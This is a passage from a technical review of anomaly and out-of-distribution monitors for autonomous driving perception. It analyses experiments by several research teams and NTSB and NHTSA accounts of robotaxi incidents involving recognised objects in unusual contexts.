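- An operating-domain monitor checks whether the system is being used under the conditions its designers specified, such as clear daylight, often with the help of other sensors.
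- An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training data, without looking at the model.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of error in the model's internal features or output.

Under this scheme, the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores used on road anomalies belong to the last kind, although their developers usually call them out-of-distribution detectors.

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a model that finds the runway in images of an aircraft's landing approach. The table gives percentages of all 2,212 synthetic test images.

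| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out of distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Out of model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The error-detection monitor caught about as many errors as the others and rejected fewer than half as many correct answers. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but about three-quarters of the images they rejected were ones the model had got right.

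The result changed when the team corrupted the images. Under the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of images, apparently because the noise disturbed the features it relies on. The out-of-distribution monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image, which may be acceptable if such corruption is rare. There is a strong case for judging monitors by the errors they catch, but that doesn't mean a monitor should check only the model.

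Applying the idea to driving requires deciding which model f is. If f is the object detector, "stop sign" is arguably the correct output for a stop sign on a billboard, and the monitor should not raise an alarm. If f is the whole car and Ω(x) is the correct action, stopping on the freeway for that sign is an error, and the monitor should raise an alarm. The definition allows both readings, but neither set of experiments involved a vehicle's actions.

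### Labels for a scene and an action together

Adejumo and colleagues label a scene and the car's action together as normal or anomalous, rather than labeling the scene alone. If the scene contains a picture of a stop sign, driving on is normal and braking is an anomaly. The labels are reversed for a charged fire hose.

Their catalogue has six fields for each of its 112 scenarios. Five of the fields appear here for two scenarios. The sixth is a one-sentence summary used as the starting point for generating video.

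| Field | Fire hose | Brake lights |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Fire hose | Brake lights |
| Nominal context | Coiled on a fire engine | On the vehicle ahead in the same lane |
| Displaced context | Charged and lying across a lane | On a life-size car in a video advertisement at night |
| Normal action | Stop, and wait to be waved through | Keep speed and lane |
| Anomalous action | Treat it as debris and drive over it | Brake sharply |

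Every scenario has a normal clip and an anomalous one. The catalogue covers two opposite failures, reacting to something harmless and ignoring a hazard that looks unusual. Its ten categories include unusual cargo, emergency scenes, reflections and displays, and look-alikes of traffic signs and signals. The team based 42 of the scenarios on documented incidents and extrapolated the other 70.

The monitor has two stages:

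1. A vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, watches up to two and a half seconds of video, ending two and a half seconds before the clip does. It doesn't see how the clip ends. It predicts what the car should do: continue, slow, stop or wait.
2. Software estimates the car's speed and heading over the clip and summarises them in a sentence, such as that the vehicle slowed from about 45 mph to a complete stop. The model then compares this motion with its prediction.

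Let ê be the expected action, c(a) the type of motion observed, and M(ê) the types compatible with ê. The clip is anomalous if c(a) ∉ M(ê), under these rules:

| Expected action | Compatible motion |
|---|---|
| Continue or slow | Continued or slowed |
| Stop | Stopped or waited |
| Wait | Waited |

For a billboard with a stop sign, the model predicted "continue" as the car's action. The car stopped, which the monitor's rules treat as incompatible with "continue", so the monitor reported an anomaly. However, the rules are too coarse to flag a car that keeps its speed when it should slow down, or one that slows for no reason.

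The team tested the monitor on 235 generated clips, 110 anomalous and 125 normal, from 15 families of scenarios. For comparison, the same model judged the clips in one step from the video alone.

| | One step, video only | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.5% (175 of 235) | 83.0% (195 of 235) |
| Recall | 0.536 (59 of 110) | 0.773 (85 of 110) |
| False positive rate | 7.2% (9 of 125) | 12.0% (15 of 125) |

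The two-stage monitor missed 25 anomalies, compared with 51 for the simpler one, but raised six more false alarms. Describing the motion in a sentence seems to have helped considerably. On a subset of 80 clips, a model given the compatibility rules was 83.8% accurate when the motion was described in a sentence and 67.5% accurate when it was given as a list of raw numbers. With the video alone, accuracy was 75.0%.

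Adejumo and colleagues also ran a variant in which a person marked the decision time in each clip, and the first stage watched the video up to that point. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 82.1%, and they broke down this variant's results by type of failure. The monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions (recall 0.929) but only 19 of 40 ignored hazards (recall 0.475). It was much better at recognising that a picture of a stop sign requires no action than that an odd-looking hazard does require one. In many cases, missing a hazard is more dangerous than reacting needlessly, although a needless stop on a freeway is dangerous too.

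Once the monitor had a usable expectation, the comparison in the second stage was right on 180 of 181 clips. Working out what a scene requires was harder. On a 72-clip subset used to choose the model, Qwen3.8-27B named exactly the right action from the early part of the video in only 31 cases, the best result of the eight configurations.

Half of the two-stage variant's 42 errors came from a single family of 31 clips showing a road mural. It was right on 10 of these clips, and the simpler method was right on 19. Without them, the two-stage monitor would score 90% and the simpler method 76%. One kind of scene can therefore shift the overall result by several points, which is a reason not to read much into the exact percentages.

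### The limits of generated video

All the footage, including the clips based on documented incidents, came from Cosmos 3, NVIDIA's video-generating model. Generating the clips avoids the danger of filming enough real examples of events such as a car driving over fire hoses. But Adejumo and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show how the monitor would perform with real cameras on real roads. The car's motion is also estimated from the generated images, accurately enough to tell stopping from continuing but not to give a reliable speed.

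The team generated the normal and anomalous clips of each scenario separately, so the clips may differ in more than the car's motion. If the clips with needless braking also tended to have larger billboards, for example, a model could guess the label from billboard size. A better test would keep the scene fixed and change only the car's motion, but the study didn't include one. The two methods also differ in several ways at once (information about motion, explicit rules and separate stages), so we can't tell which difference produced the gain.

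The task was probably easier because reviewers regenerated or excluded clips in which the object, the action or the estimated motion was unclear. The team also tried more than 30 wordings on the same 235 clips before choosing the instruction that tells the model to distinguish real objects from pictures. Adding that instruction to the one-step method raised accuracy from 62.1% to 74.5%, but some of that gain may not carry over to new clips.

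A further experiment shows how much familiarity with particular scenarios can help. The team retrained the first stage on some clips and tested it on others. Accuracy was 93.6% when variants of the same scenario appeared in both training and test clips, but at most 73.6% when the team kept whole groups of scenes out of training, which was lower than without any retraining.

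## Why class-based detectors miss recognised objects

Suppose the three-class network from the sofa example processes an image of a stop sign printed on a billboard. For a pixel on the sign, the network outputs logits of 0 for road, 1 for car and 8 for traffic sign. The exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 2,980.96, which add up to 2,984.68. The probability of "traffic sign" is therefore 2,980.96 / 2,984.68 = 0.999, and the energy is −ln 2,984.68 = −8.0.

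| Pixel | Logits (road, car, sign) | Highest probability | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 10, 1, 1 | over 0.99 | 0.002 | −10.0 |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 0, 1, 8 | 0.999 | 0.010 | −8.0 |
| Sofa | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.02 | −2.68 |

On all three scores, the printed sign is close to the road and far from the sofa. Moving the energy threshold to −9 would flag the printed sign, but also every real stop sign with the same logits. If printed and real signs have the same distribution of logits, recall on printed signs equals the false positive rate on real ones at any threshold. A threshold that flags 5% of real signs also flags 5% of printed ones, which is no better than guessing. A faded or tilted poster may score a little differently, but a better print would remove that difference.

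*CORE* (2026), which proposes a new detection score, describes confident logits on unfamiliar inputs as a "fundamental blind spot" of logit-based scores. The network computes its logits as ℓ = Wz, where z is a vector of features and W holds the weights of the last layer. Any component of z that W maps to zero does not affect ℓ.

A score computed from z could detect a difference that the logits lose, but only if z contains it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it often doesn't, because training rewards only features that help separate the known classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because dog features overlapped with cat features. If the training data gives printed and real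 stop signs the same label, the network is even less likely to learn features that separate them.

### Why better calibration doesn't help

Correcting overconfidence does not help distinguish the sign from a real sign with the same logits. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A common correction divides all logits by a constant. Dividing by 2 turns the sign's logits into 0, 0.5 and 4, and its top probability falls from 0.999 to 0.954. The real sign's top probability falls by the same amount.

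If "traffic sign" is the right label for the printed sign, the network has made no error that calibration could reveal. This was the point of Elhafsi and colleagues' thought experiment.

Guérin and colleagues mention a definition under which a set of images is out of distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a limit chosen by the user. If a network labels 100 photographs of billboard stop signs "traffic sign" and the annotators accept that label, accuracy is 100% and the set is in distribution. If the annotators insist on "picture of a traffic sign", the same network's accuracy on the same photographs is zero and the set is out of distribution.

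Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which known label fits from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution. A photograph of several objects can have high label uncertainty and still be an ordinary training image, while classifiers often give unfamiliar images confident labels. Across 14 image classifiers, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. No known label was right for the unfamiliar images in those tests. The billboard is even harder for these methods because a known label fits it.

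### A test in simulated traffic

Elhafsi and colleagues tested class-based detectors against a language-model monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator. They built 69 cases by hand, spread over suburban, urban, rural and highway maps:

- 10 with ordinary stop signs and 10 with ordinary traffic lights
- 16 with a stop sign pictured on a billboard or poster
- 18 with a truck carrying a traffic light
- 15 with a "strange object" in the next lane, which was an aeroplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot or a train

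The simulator gave the car's planner the positions of the map's own signs and lights, and YOLOv8, a standard object detector, looked for any others. The staged edge cases made the car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway.

The monitor worked in four steps:

1. Twice a second, OWL-ViT, a detector that takes object names as text, turned the camera image into a list of objects. The team's vocabulary paired each object with phrases such as "near the road", so the list included some context.
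2. Software put the list into a prompt with a worked example, in which a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon that the car might take for a green light.
3. For each object, a language model answered whether it was common, whether it could influence the car, whether the car could drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.
4. The model then classified each object and the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

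The language model was text-davinci-003, a long-superseded OpenAI model from 2022, so the monitor's scores are a poor guide to what such a system could do now. The results for the two class-based baselines don't depend on the language model.

### The two baselines

The first baseline was SCOD, short for "Sketching Curvature for OoD Detection". It estimates how much a network's answer depends on weights that the training data left undetermined. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, built it as follows:

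1. Before the network goes into use, they measure how small changes to its weights would alter its output on the training data. The averages form a matrix, F_train, called the Fisher information.
2. Some changes would have spoiled the training predictions, so the data fix the weights firmly in those directions. Other changes would have made no difference, so in those directions the weights could have taken many values.
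3. For a new image x, they compute the same kind of matrix, F_x, and compare the two:

score = Tr(F_x · Σ), with Σ = ½ (M · F_train + I / 2ε²)⁻¹

Here M is the number of training examples, ε is the assumed spread of the weights before training, I is the identity matrix, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score approximates how much the output would change, on average, if the weights varied as much as the training data allow.

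In a network with two weights, if M · F_train has 99 and 0 on its diagonal and 1/2ε² is 1, then Σ has 0.005 and 0.5 on its diagonal. An input that depends on the first weight, with F_x entries of 4 and 0, scores 0.02. An input that depends on the second, with entries of 0 and 4, scores 2, a hundred times as much.

A printed stop sign is like the input that scores 0.02, because the network recognises it with the same weights it uses for real signs. Softmax confidence lowers the score further, because F_x contains a factor of size 1 − Σpᵢ², which is 0.61 for the sofa pixel in the table and 0.0025 for the printed sign. More training images of real signs would constrain the relevant weights more tightly and lower the score again. Li and colleagues observed a similar effect when they applied the same kind of approximation to the last layer of a small classifier, which became worse at detecting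 unfamiliar images as the training data grew.

Elhafsi and colleagues applied SCOD to the classification layers of DETR, a detector that, like YOLOv8, was trained on COCO. They found that DETR performed similarly to YOLOv8 and suited the baselines better.

The other baseline was a Mahalanobis distance. The team compressed DETR's image features, fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to those from ordinary driving scenes, and flagged images that were unlikely under that mixture. This baseline therefore measured how unusual an image was relative to ordinary simulated streets, whereas SCOD measured it relative to COCO's photographs.

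### Results on odd scenes

Elhafsi and colleagues divided each drive into intervals in which an anomaly was or wasn't in view. They counted an anomaly as found if the detector raised at least one alarm while the anomaly was visible, but they counted false alarms separately for every observation. The 49 anomalous drives produced 50 such intervals. The team set each baseline's threshold so that it flagged 5% of observations on ordinary drives.

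| | Language-model monitor | SCOD | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: stop sign on a billboard (16) | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Recall: traffic light on a truck (19) | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Recall: strange object (15) | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Recall: all anomalies (50) | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate: ordinary drives | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| False positive rate: all normal observations | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

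The billboard row fits the arithmetic best. SCOD found two of the 16 printed signs and the monitor found 15.

The overall comparison with SCOD is less clear because the monitor raised about three times as many false alarms. It flagged 46% of observations at ordinary traffic lights. SCOD would have found more anomalies at a lower threshold, though the published figures don't show how many. The Mahalanobis distance is easier to compare with the monitor because their overall false positive rates were similar, at 0.21 and 0.22 respectively. The Mahalanobis distance found 24 anomalies, and the monitor found 46.

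Scoring by interval also tends to give a higher recall than scoring image by image. If an anomaly stays in view for five seconds, or ten observations, a detector that raised alarms at random on 12% of observations, the monitor's false positive rate on the anomalous drives, would flag it at least once 72% of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰). This overstates what chance would achieve, because successive images are similar and real alarms tend to come in runs. Still, a recall of 0.92 per interval is much less impressive than 0.92 per image. When *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* scored GPT-4o image by image on scenes from the same dataset, recall was 0.33 at a false positive rate of 0.03.

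The best evidence for the monitor comes from a version in which the simulator supplied correct scene descriptions. Recall rose to 1.00 and the false positive rate fell to 0.08, so most of the errors had come from OWL-ViT. It sometimes detected objects "on a billboard" when there was no billboard, and once labelled a real stop sign that way. But a description such as "truck carrying a traffic light" already contains the relation that makes the scene odd. The language model only had to judge whether that relation mattered, while the class-based scores were computed without any such description.

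The language model also made mistakes. It once flagged a building beside the road, and once accepted a stop sign on a billboard on the grounds that the car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". In both cases, listing the objects in a different order reversed the result.

### The strange objects were mostly familiar

SCOD found one of the 15 strange objects. Class-based detectors are designed to find objects outside the label set, and only the robot was outside DETR's. The aeroplane, boat, elephant and train are all COCO classes that DETR had learned, so for this detector they were contextual anomalies when they appeared on the road.

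The recall of 0.07 is therefore better read as more evidence that class-based detectors miss recognised objects, and it is a poor measure of SCOD's ability to find unknown ones. If each object appeared in three of the 15 cases, SCOD missed at least two of the three robots, but there are too few cases to establish much.

The Mahalanobis distance flagged ten of the strange objects, probably because elephants and boats don't appear in the ordinary driving scenes used as its baseline. Elhafsi and colleagues add that the simulated objects looked cartoonish, which would also make them stand out. But on these drives the distance also flagged half of the observations with nothing odd in view, so the ten detections are weak evidence that it was responding to the objects.

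### Why SCOD did better on the truck

The simulated truck was a Tesla Cybertruck, and Elhafsi and colleagues noticed that the car's perception system often failed to detect it. Many of the truck scenes therefore contained a perception error as well as an odd arrangement. SCOD is designed to respond to such errors, so its recall of 0.63 on these scenes does not necessarily contradict the argument, even though trucks and traffic lights are both COCO classes.

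If that explanation is right, SCOD responded to the truck's unusual shape and would have given much the same result without the traffic light. With a truck that DETR recognised, recall might have been closer to the 0.13 SCOD reached on billboards. The experiment included neither such a truck nor an empty Cybertruck, so this remains a plausible guess.

### The order reversed for perception errors

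Elhafsi and colleagues also tested whether each method could identify mistakes by the car's object detector, such as wrong labels or misplaced boxes. They used only the ordinary drives, because on the others they would have had to decide whether labelling a pictured stop sign a "stop sign" was a mistake. For this test, they lowered the baselines' thresholds to give false positive rates of roughly 50%.

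| | Recall on perception errors | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SCOD | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Language-model monitor | 0.09 | 0.42 |

SCOD was clearly useful here, but the monitor did worse than chance, flagging 42% of correctly perceived scenes and only 9% of those with an error. This is unsurprising, because its description of the scene came from OWL-ViT and contained no information about what the car's own detector got wrong.

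Elhafsi and colleagues say the Mahalanobis distance has some ability to detect perception errors, but its recall was also below its false positive rate. At that threshold, random alarms with the same false positive rate would have caught more errors. The finding that the two kinds of monitor complement each other therefore rests on SCOD alone, at a setting that flags nearly half of the correctly perceived scenes.

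### A proof, and what it assumes

Mishra, Stricker and Rambach (2026), in *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection*, offer a proof that some detectors must fail on contextual anomalies however much training they get. One of their examples is a runner, who is normal on a track and anomalous on a highway. The argument has four premises:

1. An image shows a subject a in a context c. Write it g(a, c).
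2. Whether the image is anomalous depends on the pair. Write the correct answer h(a, c), which is 1 for an anomaly and 0 otherwise.
3. The detector first turns the image into a representation φ(x), such as an embedding, and then decides from φ(x) alone.
4. For some subject a and two contexts c and c′, the representations are equal, φ(g(a, c)) = φ(g(a, c′)), but the correct answers differ.

The detector then gives both images the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. Mishra and colleagues call this non-identifiability. The proof holds for any decision rule, because no rule can separate two identical inputs.

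The proof depends almost entirely on the fourth premise, which requires at least one pair of different photographs with identical embeddings. An embedding consists of hundreds of numbers, so two different photographs will almost never produce exactly the same one. If the embeddings are merely close, the proof no longer applies, because a sufficiently flexible rule can separate them. One identical pair also guarantees only one error, so such pairs would have to be common to explain widespread failure.

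Mishra and colleagues argue that CLIP's training favours the subject of a picture and suppresses its surroundings, so embeddings barely change with context. They support this with a two-dimensional plot in which the embeddings of normal and anomalous photographs overlap. But points that overlap in two dimensions can still be separable in the full embedding space. Gairola and colleagues also found that CLIP recognises objects less well among atypical neighbours, so the surroundings do affect its output.

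The assumption that a monitor sees only class labels is much safer for a conventional driving system, where later stages receive labels instead of embeddings. An ordinary junction and a truck carrying traffic lights can both produce the list "truck, traffic light, road", so a monitor that receives only this list must be wrong about one of them. The descriptions in Elhafsi and colleagues' experiment distinguish the two scenes by also including how the truck and the traffic lights are related.

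### Results on CAAD

To test the idea, Mishra and colleagues built CAAD, a dataset with about 23,000 generated images for training and 1,026 real photographs for testing, 479 of them anomalous. The 15 categories include parked cars, cyclists, animals and sofas, but the photographs are general web images, not views from a car.

The CC-CLIP model adds three sets of small trainable layers to CLIP. During training, text prompts steer one set towards the subject, another towards the surroundings and the third towards the whole scene, and a penalty keeps their outputs from becoming alike. The model then combines the three outputs and compares the result with two text embeddings, one describing the subject in a normal place and the other describing it in an unusual place. An image scores higher the more closely it matches the second description.

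| Method | AUROC on the real photographs, in percent |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 41.2 |
| AA-CLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to find defects | 61.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model | 73.1 |
| CC-CLIP | 80.2 |
| CC-CLIP, whole-scene part only | 60.5 |
| CC-CLIP, subject part only | 63.2 |
| CC-CLIP, surroundings part only | 58.9 |

The gap between the full model and its separate parts supports the claim that subject and context need to be compared. But CLIP's score of 41.2% fits the proof poorly, because with this many photographs an uninformative score should be within a few points of 50%. Reversing CLIP's ranking would give 58.8%, so its embeddings do carry some information about which scenes are anomalous.

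The comparison with Qwen2-VL-2B is also uneven. Mishra and colleagues trained CC-CLIP on the generated images but asked the vision-language model to rate each photograph without training it. Rewording the question lowered its score to 69.5%. The model also has only about two billion parameters, so its result is weak evidence of how larger and newer models would perform.

CC-CLIP assumes that each image has one main subject and needs that subject's name. Mishra and colleagues leave open scenes where the anomaly lies in a relation between several objects, which would include traffic lights on a truck. One of CC-CLIP's errors was a false alarm about cargo, a tent mounted on the roof of an off-road vehicle.

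### Adding classes such as "printed sign"

A developer might reply that the label set is too coarse. If the network had separate classes for "working sign" and "printed sign", labelling the billboard a "working sign" would be an error for the usual scores to detect.

Suppose the billboard pixel now gets logits of 0 for road, 1 for car, 7.5 for working sign and 7 for printed sign. The two sign classes then have probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. Maximum softmax probability could raise an alarm because of this uncertainty, but energy, at −8.0, still wouldn't. With clearer evidence, the network would classify the pixel as "printed sign", and the planner could ignore the sign.

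Something similar has worked for people. A standard detector gives the same label to a pedestrian and to a picture of one, so Gomez-Donoso, Castano-Amoros and colleagues (2023), in *Three-dimensional reconstruction using SFM for actual pedestrian classification*, added a test of whether the person is flat:

1. The system takes eight successive images from a moving camera and reconstructs the scene as a cloud of 3D points.
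2. An object detector draws a box around everything that looks like a person, and the system collects the points inside each box.
3. It looks for a single upright plane that fits at least a set share of those points. If it finds one, the "person" is a picture.

In their own street images, the method correctly classified 45 of 46 real pedestrians and 26 of 30 pictures of people. They chose the final settings on these same images, so the figures are probably optimistic. On a separate dataset from Sydney, which contained no pictures of people, it recognised 182 of 185 real pedestrians. The three errors are serious because a car that mistakes a real person for a poster may not brake. The method also tends to fail on reflections in shop windows.

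The flatness test wouldn't work for the two cases from Tesla drivers, because a real stop sign is as flat as a printed one and a traffic light on a truck is as solid as one on a pole. Each new distinction may need its own cue, and the number of distinctions grows quickly. A sign can be printed on a billboard, a shirt or the back of a bus, reflected in a window, or carried to a building site. Ten kinds of object with ten such states would make 100 classes, each needing training images.

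A single catch-all class doesn't solve this either. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the catch-all class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that the method needs training examples similar to what the system will encounter later, which is often unrealistic in fields such as autonomous driving.

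Adding classes makes most sense for cases that are common and easy to photograph, such as people on advertisements. For rarer cases, a developer has to anticipate them or wait for them to cause a failure, and Elhafsi and colleagues consider waiting unacceptable in a safety-critical system. Even an added class may not cover all its variants. A network that learned "printed sign" from billboards may look for a large rectangular frame, which a stop sign on a T-shirt doesn't have.

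## Road incidents involving recognised objects

Some of these failures have happened on public roads. The best accounts come through the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees recalls. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update. The company writes the description of the defect, so recall notices give the company's view of what went wrong.

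### Wrong expected motion

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timed record of the software's output, which shows that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never labelled her a pedestrian.

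| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
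| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Whenever an object's label changed, it discarded the earlier positions. It therefore treated the woman as standing still after most label changes, and as travelling along the adjacent lane when a label lasted. It did not predict that she would cross in front of the car until the last moments.

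The car would have had room to stop if its software had predicted the collision 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 48 metres from the woman. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², with deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³. Within those limits, stopping from 44.6 mph takes about 42 metres. The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop. It then delayed braking for another second, because Uber had added a delay out of concern about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph.

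The NTSB named the inattention of the safety operator, who had been looking at her phone, as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor. It is less clear why the software never produced the label "pedestrian". The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not consider jaywalkers, but also says the software could predict a crossing path for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk if the label stayed the same. This account explains the wrong path better than the wrong label.

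A class-based detector could plausibly have raised an alarm here. The software in effect raised one itself when it labelled her "other" 5.2 seconds before impact. But the planner treated such objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path, so the alarm had no effect. The repeated changes of label were another warning sign, although the published record lacks the class probabilities needed to calculate an anomaly score.

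The second case happened in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, came up from behind and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo recalled 444 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the company wrote that its software might have wrongly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed at a persistent angle. It did not say what motion the software had predicted, but one possibility is that the software predicted the towed vehicle would go where its wheels pointed, as it would with a driver.

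Pickups and tow trucks are ordinary vehicles, so a detector of unknown objects would probably not have flagged either. A context monitor might have, but only if its description of the scene included how the truck was towing the pickup, since "truck ahead of pickup" also describes normal traffic.

### Pictures and cargo taken for working signals

The billboard and the truck carrying traffic lights have inspired simulations and datasets, but the original incidents are poorly documented. Elhafsi and colleagues cite a news item for the truck and an online video for the billboard, but cite no investigation or recall notice for either.

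In the truck case, the Tesla's display showed traffic lights streaming through the car, so the software had recognised them. The display also suggests that the software kept placing the lights at fixed points on the road, which the car then drove through. According to Elhafsi and colleagues, traffic lights carried on a truck caused the driving system to disengage, while pictures of stop signs on billboards caused "phantom braking" (braking for no real obstacle).

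If the labels were "traffic light" and "stop sign", a class-based detector would have found no unknown object. In Elhafsi and colleagues' simulated versions, such detectors missed most of the billboards. But the Teslas' logs are not public, so the claim that the printed sign caused the braking is still an inference. A shadow or a map error could cause braking that looks the same on video.

### Missed signs and missed objects

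In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven more drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo suspended freeway driving and later recalled 3,871 vehicles.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the Phoenix cars had not recognised the signs. For the Bay Area, it wrote that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first would be a failure of perception and the second a failure of planning. The software update addressed both, so it does not show which one happened.

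A closure sign belongs to a known class, "traffic sign". If the network missed the sign, a score based on unfamiliar classes would probably have missed it too. If the network labelled the sign correctly but did not use its message, there was no unknown object to flag. Cones are not on the Cityscapes class list, so a detector built on that list could have raised an alarm, but it would also have done so at every harmless row of cones. A company that drives on American freeways very likely has a cone class, in which case the cones would not count as anomalies.

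Class-based detectors are better suited to emergency scenes because these contain objects that many label sets omit. On 12 June 2022, a driverless car from Cruise, another robotaxi company, ran over a hose in use at a fire in San Francisco. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, described the incident in *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), which opposed a rapid expansion of Cruise's service. In January 2023, firefighters had to break the window of another Cruise car to stop it from reaching their hoses.

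Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, published 55 fire department reports about driverless cars. In one, from 9 May 2023, a Cruise car ran over several lengths of hose outside a fire station, causing several thousand dollars of damage. Another describes two Cruise cars that drove through caution tape on 21 March 2023 and snagged downed wires from the city's transit system. The wires carried no current. The cars continued uphill with the wires caught on their roof equipment until the tension stopped them.

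A downed wire fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, so a class-based detector could in principle have flagged it. However, the wire would have been hard to detect because it covers very few pixels.

In the report, quoted by Mission Local, the firefighter concluded that the car had failed to recognise the wire. That is a reasonable reading of the car's behaviour, but the firefighter could not see the software's output. Cruise's software might have missed the wire, labelled it as something harmless, or detected it and treated it as safe to drive through. The same uncertainty applies to the hoses.

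In a more recent example, at least two Waymo cars drove through lit fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire*. The empty car caught fire, and a passenger in the other filmed a firework exploding as the car continued through an intersection. Waymo was investigating two days later, according to WFTV's *Waymo cars drive over lit fireworks on July 4, company investigates* (2026). Fireworks are also outside the Cityscapes list, and a bright, unfamiliar object in the middle of the road is a good candidate for an alarm. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's software has a class for fireworks.

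### Rules not applied

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing, and must stay stopped until it has finished. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses, or began to, and then drove on. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

1. The software has a feature that keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses.
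2. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.
3. After that, the software sometimes wrongly concluded that the waiting car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car moved off to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The car had recognised the bus and started to follow the right rule, but another rule overrode it. An ideal detector of unknown objects would not have raised an alert, because "bus" is a Cityscapes class. Nor would an ideal detector of unusual arrangements, because a school bus picking up children is common. The error appears only in the car's action, which Adejumo and colleagues designed their monitor to check. The documented incidents behind their scenarios include one in which a vehicle passed a school bus.

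Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, but the problem continued. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

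In this incident, the software's request for help served as a timely warning, but the human assistant gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave that answer, what the assistant could see, or why the software needed to ask. A more sensitive detector would not have helped unless the car could also have checked the answer against its own camera images.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio approached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but still drove in. The flood swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026).

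Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they could slow without stopping for floodwater on higher-speed roads, according to the report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo left the field for the cause blank. The software may have underestimated the water's depth, or it may have had no suitable rule for stopping on a fast road. The first remedy was to keep cars away from places and weather where such floods were likely, which would reduce the danger in either case.

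Waymo's software detected the water in the flooded lane and slowed the vehicle. A class-based detector might well have flagged the water too, because Cityscapes has no class for it, but that would have helped only if it had triggered a stronger response.

### Why the cases do not give a frequency

Recall notices contain large numbers, but these count vehicles with the software, not failures.

| Recall | Vehicles | Events described in the notice |
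|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 444 | 2 collisions |
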